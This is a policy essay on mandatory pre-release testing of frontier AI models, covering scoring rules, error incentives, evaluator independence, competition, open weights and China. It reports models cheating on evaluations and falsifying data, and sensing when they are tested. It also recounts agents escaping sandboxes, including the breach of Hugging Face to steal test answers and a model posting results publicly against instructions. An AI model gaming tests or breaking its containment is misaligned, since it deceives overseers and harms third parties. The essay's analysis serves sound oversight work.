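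More realistic tests help to some extent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The AI Security Institute says that models considered that they might be in a test much less often in its simulation of a coding agent than in the software the simulation was built on. It also checked whether models could tell the simulation from real coding sessions by its staff. Such checks show how convincing a test is, but as models improve, evaluators will have to keep improving the simulations.

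### When the scoring rule decides the result

Evaluators who agree on what happened in a test may still disagree about how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before the model's release. METR normally reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

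GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could score such attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
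| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a law required additional safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first rule but not under the other two. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. But a model that cheats more can then get a lower capability score, so a developer that had done nothing to stop its model cheating might find it easier to stay below the legal limit.

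METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but it depended partly on information from the model's developer.

GPT-5.6 Sol was not unusual in cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to take out-of-scope or prohibited actions in some of its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models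 did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that how a developer trains its model affects how often it cheats.

When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so UK AISI's staff read the records of test runs themselves before publishing a capability result. This takes time, and UK AISI warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may make it difficult.

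### How errors weaken the incentive

Errors in a test affect a developer's financial incentive to be careful. Suppose that proper safety work on a model costs $60 million, and that failing the official test costs $100 million in delay and repairs. If the test has no errors, a careful developer pays $60 million and a careless one pays $100 million, so being careful is cheaper.

Now suppose that the test passes 30 per cent of careless developers' models and fails 20 per cent of careful developers' models. A careful developer still pays $60 million for safety work and has a 20 per cent chance of losing another $100 million, so its expected cost is $80 million. A careless developer has a 70 per cent chance of losing $100 million, so its expected cost is $70 million, which now makes carelessness the cheaper choice.

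| Test | Careless models passed | Careful models failed | Expected cost of being careful | Expected cost of being careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | $60 million | $100 million |
| Noisy | 30% | 20% | $80 million | $70 million |
| Noisy, with a higher pass mark | 10% | 45% | $105 million | $90 million |
| More accurate | 10% | 10% | $70 million | $90 million |

The test makes it worthwhile for a developer to spend on safety work only up to the cost of failing the test multiplied by (1 − false pass rate − false failure rate). If failing costs $100 million, that limit is $50 million with the noisy test, so a developer would not spend $60 million.

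Raising the pass mark doesn't necessarily help. In the third row, the higher mark keeps out most careless models but also delays nearly half of the careful ones, and being careless is still cheaper. A heavier penalty would restore the incentive to be careful. If failing the noisy test cost $200 million, a careful developer would expect to pay $100 million and a careless one $140 million. But $40 million of the careful developer's expected cost would come from the test's mistakes. A more accurate test avoids most of that cost.

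Errors in a test can also lead developers to do more than the minimum. If a false failure costs a careful developer $100 million, another $10 million of safety work that cuts the chance of one from 20 to 5 per cent would save $15 million on average, so it would be worth doing. Developers have this incentive only if more work makes a false failure less likely, which it doesn't when the errors come from faulty software or an ambiguous instruction.

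The chance that a careless developer passes also depends on the rules for repeated attempts. If it could submit the same model three times, with a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, it would have a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the attempts together, or by requiring evidence that the developer had fixed the fault.

Nobody knows the real error rates, partly because experts don't agree on where the pass mark should be. In one of OpenAI's newer biology tests, models predict how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI set a provisional danger threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that choosing the number was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold, but that is reassuring only if the threshold is roughly right.

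### The testers' resources and independence

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, although most leading developers are American. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington.

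The public has seen little of what they found. In June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings to the companies privately, especially if some were classified, so the system cards don't show that its tests were worse. In July, however, UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two institutes found that the model trailed leading American models in cyber capability.

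A compulsory test would need much more capacity than either institute uses for voluntary tests. Suppose the NSA had enough specialists to examine one model thoroughly in 30 days, and three developers submitted models in the same week. Even with the 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act, the agency could finish only two before the deadline, and the third developer could release its model anyway. The agency could instead examine all three less thoroughly, but it would then make more errors.

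Evaluators can depend on developers for access and permission to publish, as well as for money. Hatheway notes that METR gets early access and computing credits from AI companies. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. For that reason, it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A law could give evaluators the right to access models and publish their findings, so that they wouldn't have to rely on a developer's goodwill.

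Government testers face political pressure instead. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the decision was attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

### Inspecting the work as well as the model

An imperfect test can still catch the least careful developers. Even the noisy test in the example stops seven out of ten careless models. Differences between models can also be large enough for a crude test to detect. In the research task where Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's awareness of tests makes the exact size of the improvement doubtful, but an evaluator wouldn't need thousands of runs to notice GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. A test is much less useful for distinguishing a thorough developer from one that does a fairly good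 job but skips the slowest work.

A regulator would have to look at a developer's work to tell whether the developer was careful. Training records could show whether the company had trained its model on material from the tests. Testing records could show which version of the model the company examined and for how long.

The regulator could also require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI has published a template for one kind, in which the developer argues that its model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. In a safety case, the developer must explain why its tests were sufficient, and an evaluator can question each step. A well-written argument may still be wrong, so the regulator needs staff who know enough to find its errors.

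Some questions require inspection that continues after the test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious and that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught and reported some of them. If a later model shows fewer faults, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. UK AISI has begun to provide some of this scrutiny by trying to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors.

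Inspection requires more judgement than a standard test, so two inspectors might treat similar companies differently. The regulator could reduce this problem by starting with simple facts, such as how many days each test took, who ran it and whether the company ended it early. A developer in a hurry can run a test badly without breaking any rule, but it would have to falsify its records to hide these facts.

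## Does the same test cost every developer the same, and whom does it miss?

Even an error-free test would burden some developers more than others. A large company can easily spare the money and staff time it requires, but the delay can cost it a great deal.

### Fixed costs and lost time

A developer has to prepare its model for outside testers, answer their questions and fix what they find. Much of this work is the same however much the company earns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launching the model, the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost only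 about $1 million. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI also sent technical staff to Washington to answer the government's questions. A start-up with 40 engineers could probably pay for the computing time, but it might not be able to spare anyone to go to Washington.

Suppose all of this costs $20 million per model. The company in the earlier example has revenue running at $50 billion a year and doubling annually. A second company is growing just as fast, but from $200 million a year. The table shows what a 30-day review costs each of them. The cost of delay again depends on whether the customers a company missed during the review sign up on release day.

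| Current annual revenue | Fixed cost | Cost of a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $20 million | $120 million to $3.9 billion |
| $200 million | $20 million | $0.5 million to $16 million |

The fixed cost is 10 per cent of the small company's current annual revenue and 0.04 per cent of the large one's. The large company loses at least six times as much from the delay as from the fixed cost, while the small one loses more from the fixed cost, even on the worst estimate of the delay. A small developer would therefore benefit most if the government paid for the tests, and a large one if the government finished them quickly. Taxpayers would bear more of the fixed cost under the NSA review in the American AI Security Act than under the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

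### Who gains when everyone waits

Delay most harms the company that is about to take the lead. A typical lead lasts about seven weeks. Suppose firm B has the best model on the market, firm A finishes a better one on day 0, and B finishes a still better one on day 49.

| Length of review | A releases | B releases | A leads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 days |
| 30 days for both | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 days |
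| 60 days for A, 30 for B | Day 60 | Day 79 | 19 days |
| 30 days for A, 60 for B | Day 30 | Day 109 | 79 days |

If both firms wait 30 days, A's lead lasts as long as before but starts a month later, and B's old model stays ahead during that month. B gets this extra month only once, because its next model has to wait too. An exemption for models finished before the law took effect would instead give the extra month to A, which could release on day 0 and lead until day 79. Companies will therefore lobby over the starting date of a testing law even if they agree on everything else.

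Unequal reviews do more lasting damage. A loses 61 per cent of its lead when it has to wait 30 days longer than B. B gains as much as it would by skipping its own 30-day review. The American AI Security Act would allow this, since the NSA could extend one company's review by 30 days and not another's. An extension makes sense if the testers have found something dangerous in A's model, but not if they are simply busy. The regulations could allow extensions only when the agency gives a reason related to the model.

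### Do the leaders want rules they already meet?

A company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule costs its competitors even more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Regulatory capture is a broader charge that companies have gained control of their regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ large safety teams and in 2024 agreed to government testing, so a law requiring both might add little to their costs.

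Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes two critics who suspect such a motive. Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". He believes many of their safety concerns are genuine but points out that cheaper competitors threaten them just as they seek money from public investors. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for slower development while Chinese models undercut their prices. She is talking about the pace of research, but a company with that motive could also support mandatory tests.

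Thresholds based on computing power or revenue can exempt small companies. The $200 million company in the example might never pay the $20 million, and the leaders would bear most of the cost and almost all of the delay. Thresholds work less well for a newcomer that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has few customers yet. A computing threshold would make it pay the full fixed cost, while a revenue threshold would exempt it even if its model were as capable as the leader's, and the leader would have to compete with an untested model. The government could avoid this choice by testing every capable model and charging developers according to their revenue.

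The critics are right that the leaders may already meet the rule, but a testing floor makes hasty developers do what careful ones already do, so it will always cost the hasty ones more. That is fair if the required tests find real dangers, but it becomes regulatory capture if the rule requires something expensive that the leaders happen to have and that makes nobody safer.

Much therefore depends on who writes the tests. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has offered the government evaluations and tools for use across the industry. One proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. This is harder on the leaders than on their followers, because jailbreaking a mediocre model gives an attacker few new abilities. But Anthropic also promises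 to start deploying protections immediately after it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity. A developer whose model anyone can download can't do that, so a law that copied this promise could shut out some of the leaders' cheapest competitors.

The leading AI developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests that, in return, they should have to publish capable models for anyone to download, on a predictable schedule and after independent risk evaluations. It admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

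### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the US government delayed or withdrew models from two competing companies within a few weeks, without a common rule.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

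In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified as the government's "trusted partner". The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

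The Commerce Department issued the order. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but the test results had little influence.

On 26 June officials allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models, Ghaffary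 and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They also report that the order raised doubts about whether export controls can legally regulate access to an AI model.

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, but at the government's request it gave the model to only about 20 partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved access customer by customer. Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were involved. Quartz reports that CAISI evaluated the model, and that its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity were among the reasons for the scrutiny. Transformer says that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve it. Both accounts can be true if CAISI ran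 the tests and others made the decisions. The administration approved a general release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

The next table compares the actual events with three alternatives. It assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and that under a common rule each company would have submitted its model on its planned release date.

| | Fable 5 on sale | GPT-5.6 on general sale | Days with only Fable on sale | Days with only GPT-5.6 on sale |
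|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | From 9 June | From 26 June | 17 | 0 |
| Government stops only Fable | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July | From 26 June | 3 | 5 |
| What happened | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July | From 9 July | 11 | 0 |
| 30-day review for both | From 9 July | From 26 July | 17 | 0 |

The common review would have made customers wait longer than the government's decisions did. But Anthropic would have kept its full 17-day head start, and both companies would have known the timetable in advance. Instead, Anthropic's position depended on whether officials also chose to delay OpenAI. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have been alone on the market for five days because of a report from a third company.

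Case-by-case decisions can also favour some customers over others. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. If one security firm got GPT-5.6 two weeks before a competitor, it gained a small head start.

Anthropic argued that applying the standard officials had used for Fable to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. If that is right, it supports a common rule, because officials would soon have to relax an impossible standard if they had to apply it to the whole industry. When they can choose cases, they can apply it to a single company for 18 days.

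Discretion lets officials act quickly. They acted three days after Fable's release on evidence that had not come from the government's own tests, and no government wants to wait for a scheduled review when a model turns out to be dangerous. A law could keep an emergency power for such cases and require officials to give reasons and meet a deadline. Anthropic itself supports a power to block releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

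Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that some members of Congress had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. By early December there were three new or revised bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which they say would formalise the administration's current approach. The draft SAFE AI Act would make models meet government safety standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A licence requirement alone would not end unequal treatment, since officials could still approve one company's model faster than another's. Published standards and deadlines would make that harder.

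### Small developers and open-weight models

A testing floor with a threshold misses every developer below the threshold. That does little harm if their models are far behind, but a company's size doesn't reliably show how capable its model is. For example, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

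When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, modify and run the model. A company that starts from an open-weight model can produce a very capable one while using little computing power itself, so a threshold based on computing power may miss the company unless the law also counts the power used to train the original. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it.

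Anthropic could switch Fable off for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and many are available on Hugging Face. A regulator therefore learns little from testing an open-weight model's safeguards, and the model would have to pass on its capabilities alone. OpenAI could sell GPT-6.1 Terra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity because the company controls the safeguards, but an open-weight model with the same abilities would probably have to fail. The same safety standard is therefore harder for open-weight developers to meet, but the difference reflects the danger of releasing the weights.

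In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. At the rate the Epoch index has risen since 2024, that gap is about five points. British and American tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also suggest a lag on cyber tasks. If Mozilla's estimate is roughly right, a dangerous ability that tests keep from the public in closed models could appear in a downloadable model about four months later. Companies could use that time to repair their software, but a floor that exempted open-weight models would mostly postpone the danger.

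The exemption would matter less in the race to build the best model. Four months is more than twice as long as a typical lead, so an open-weight developer would not overtake a company that waited 30 days. Open-weight developers compete mainly on price and flexibility. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of the American demand handled by OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different AI models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's users may care more about price than most, though its records also exclude models that companies run on their own machines. Testing would have little effect on a price difference this large, since its fixed cost in the example was 0.04 per cent of the large company's revenue.

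### Would a domestic floor hand the lead to China?

Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. The Fable order raised similar worries. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics thought the shutdown had given Chinese developers valuable time.

If American companies are four months ahead, a 30-day review would cut their lead in released models to about three months, and a 60-day review to about two. The loss would not grow with every release, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one. It could be larger if the tests often found faults that took months to fix.

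It could also be smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers can't do this until they have access to the stronger model, so a later American release would also delay some of the Chinese followers.

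Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the size of the US lead over China is what worries people in Washington. When Qian asked how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. The essay examines several advantages that people attribute to China and finds most overstated. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. These arguments concern a slowdown in research, and they apply even more strongly to a 30-day test that lets research continue.

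The House Homeland Security Committee is also worried about dependence on Chinese technology, which could develop even if American models were more capable. American phone carriers bought cheap equipment from Huawei for years, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions. A floor that applied only to American developers would leave some of the most widely used foreign models untested and give them a small additional advantage.

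But a country can also test foreign models by making the test a condition of selling there. The EU's duties already apply to any covered model placed on its market, and Sexton wants American vetting to cover every company that releases a frontier model in the United States. A Chinese company that sold its model to American customers would then wait the same 30 days as OpenAI. Companies are more likely to accept this condition when the market is larger.

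The threat of losing market access gives a regulator less power over a developer that gives its weights away, since the developer may have no sales in the country. The Manhattan Institute notes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms can offer open-weight models to their own customers. A law could forbid these companies to host a model that had not passed the test, but it would not cover people who ran the model privately. A regulator can test published weights without the developer's cooperation, so testing a foreign open-weight model is easier than stopping people from using it.

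The United States has not yet chosen this approach. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation, but no general ban on Chinese models. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule to address the loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Such a rule may slow those developers, but it doesn't require them to test their models. The six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers only American companies, so no Chinese competitor has to do the same.

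China may itself restrict what its developers release. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to a list of technologies that companies may not export freely, many of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register before licensing these technologies abroad, but that it isn't clear what counts as exporting an AI model. If publishing weights counts, Beijing could limit the supply of open-weight models. It might also stop a Chinese developer from giving a foreign regulator the information needed for a thorough test.

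### Recognising another country's tests

If two countries each required a 30-day review and the reviews ran one after the other, a developer would wait 60 days, which is longer than a typical lead lasts. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's results, so the developer would go through only one review.

Both countries would have to test the same version of the model for the same dangers, and give their testers similar amounts of time and computing power. They would need similar pass marks, or results detailed enough for each to apply its own. They would also have to share evidence, some of it classified, and agree on which changes to the model require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could save time by having its model tested in the more lenient country.

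Britain and the United States should find this easiest, since their institutes have agreed to share research and testing. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, citing Politico. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, although UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If testing were compulsory, the same policy would force the two countries to test one after the other.

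The secrecy of the American framework is another obstacle, because Britain could hardly accept a pass under a standard it had not seen. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Recognition between the United States and China is much less likely, because neither government would trust the other to judge a model that could attack its networks. They could still publish the dangers they test for and the methods they use. Each country would run its own tests, but a developer could prepare for both sets together and submit its model to both countries at the same time.

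## Does a test at release slow the work inside the laboratory?

If every mandatory review takes the same time, the models on sale are always somewhat older than they would be without review. But they keep improving at the same rate, because developers can train the next model during the review.

### What a fixed delay does

Suppose a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every 120 days. In the table, the best finished model scores 100 on day 0, and developers release each model as soon as its review ends.

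| | Best finished model | Best released model, 30-day review | Best released model, 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 84 | 71 |
| Day 120 | 200 | 168 | 141 |
| Day 240 | 400 | 336 | 283 |
| Day 360 | 800 | 673 | 566 |

With a 30-day review, customers on day 120 use the best model that developers had finished by day 90. Thirty days is a quarter of the doubling time, so that model has 2^(−1/4), or 84 per cent, of the newest model's capability. A 30-day delay therefore lowers the capability of released models by about 16 per cent, and a 60-day delay by about 29 per cent. These percentages stay constant, and the capability in each column still doubles every 120 days.

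How large the gap looks depends on the measure. On the Epoch index, a 30-day delay costs the public just over one point.

Released models would improve more slowly if reviews kept getting longer. Suppose regulators started with a 30-day review and added 30 days every year because newer models were harder to test. The capability of released models would then double about every 130 days, while that of finished models would still double every 120.

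Pausing research, unlike delaying release, would put a developer further behind each year. If a developer had to halt all work on its next model for two weeks in every four-month cycle, capability would double every 134 days. Its best model would be 20 per cent below its original course after one year, 35 per cent after two and 48 per cent after three. With a 30-day release review instead, released models would still be only 16 per cent lower after three years.

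A single halt pushes the whole schedule back by a fixed amount. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 applied to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If no other work could continue during the delay, Anthropic's best model would be about 22 per cent lower on any later date than it would otherwise have been, but the company wouldn't fall further behind.

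### How a release test could slow research

The most obvious way a release test could slow research is by reducing revenue. In the earlier example, a company with revenue running at $50 billion a year lost between $120 million and $3.9 billion from a 30-day delay. The higher figure is about 5 per cent of that year's revenue, so a proportional cut would reduce the research budget by about 5 per cent. A company with eager investors could borrow the difference, while one short of money might have to cut much more.

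A delay also postpones what developers learn from their customers. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If researchers need the lessons from one model to train the next, making customers wait 30 days could delay the next model too. Researchers can still learn some of those lessons from colleagues who use the model during the review.

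Testing also takes staff away from other work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects after a breach in July 2026 to move engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. An ordinary release test would need far fewer people than that emergency did.

If a model fails, its developer has to repair it, and the people repairing it can't work on its successor. The developer doesn't necessarily have to start again. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says OpenAI hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, for more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes.

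A test result would slow research most if the developer had to stop other work until it had fixed a fault. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already included a rule of this kind. Once a model reached the Critical level, the company had to have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

In August 2026, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept many tasks involving the model on hold until it had upgraded the systems they ran on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI's expanded monitoring also made the monitored activity use about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI's own rules for research caused these costs and delays, but a law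 could attach similar rules to a failed release test.

### How it could speed research up

Until a developer releases a new model, it doesn't need chips to run that model for customers. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers and 40 per cent for research, and a new model would increase customers' use by a tenth. Delaying the model by a month would free 6 per cent of the company's chips. If the company could use them all for research, its researchers would have 15 per cent more computing power that month. They would gain nothing if customers used the old model more in the meantime, or if the company rented its chips by the hour and rented fewer.

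Developers can also use an unreleased model for their own research, with or without a review. But the review keeps the model from outside researchers and rivals for another 30 days, which widens the developer's advantage over them. If the review were very slow or expensive, a developer might keep its best model for internal use and never submit it.

Nobody has published measurements of these effects. I expect them to be small in both directions for a large company and a 30-day review.

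### Dangers before release

A release test also comes too late for some dangers. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared such tests with car crash tests and clinical trials for medical devices, where most of the danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, so METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were a better comparison. Laboratories that handle them need strict security long before there is a product to sell.

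METR described three dangers. Someone could steal the model's weights, and that risk remains even if the developer stops using the model, because the weights still exist. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

METR therefore wanted developers to forecast their next models' abilities, and to test for dangerous ones at least before staff began using a model widely. It also recommended better security and monitoring, more openness about unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR still considered release tests necessary because they can prevent many harms by outside users.

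### The Hugging Face breach

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and cut them off from the internet, except for a service that installed software packages.

According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

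One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale that month, though with its normal safeguards. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release test would not have covered it. The government had reviewed GPT-5.6 before its launch.

Better control of internal work might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

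The breach is strong evidence for METR's warning about models that act against their developer's intentions. It is weaker evidence about theft or misuse by employees, and the models seem to have been trying only to get the answers to a test. The breach also exposes a risk in capability testing, which often uses models with reduced safeguards. A law that required more of these tests would need rules for containing the models.

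OpenAI had disclosed another case the day before it took responsibility for the breach. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks behaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. The model was told to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

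This case supports METR's concern about internal use, but it also shows that earlier testing would not be enough. OpenAI found the problems because it had given the model to a limited group and watched what happened.

### Models that help build their successors

Unreleased models matter more as developers make more use of AI in their own research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. OpenAI said that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent.

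These are the companies' own figures, and neither measures how much faster research has become. A model can write most of the code while people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. If unreleased models do speed up research, they can do so during a release review, so the review will slow the work even less.

Transformer also describes how a model could quietly damage the research, for example by altering figures or hiding inconvenient results. An evaluator who tested only the finished successor model might not discover this.

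Existing rules give little protection while a model is still inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

### China's compulsory assessments

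China already requires an assessment before some AI services reach the public, so its experience is a rough check on whether such a requirement stops progress. China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI on 13 July 2023, and they took effect that August. They were the country's first legislation specifically on generative AI, according to XJTLU, a university in Suzhou.

The duty applies to public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must have a security assessment and file with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must also file their algorithms with the central office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Once a product is live, it must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

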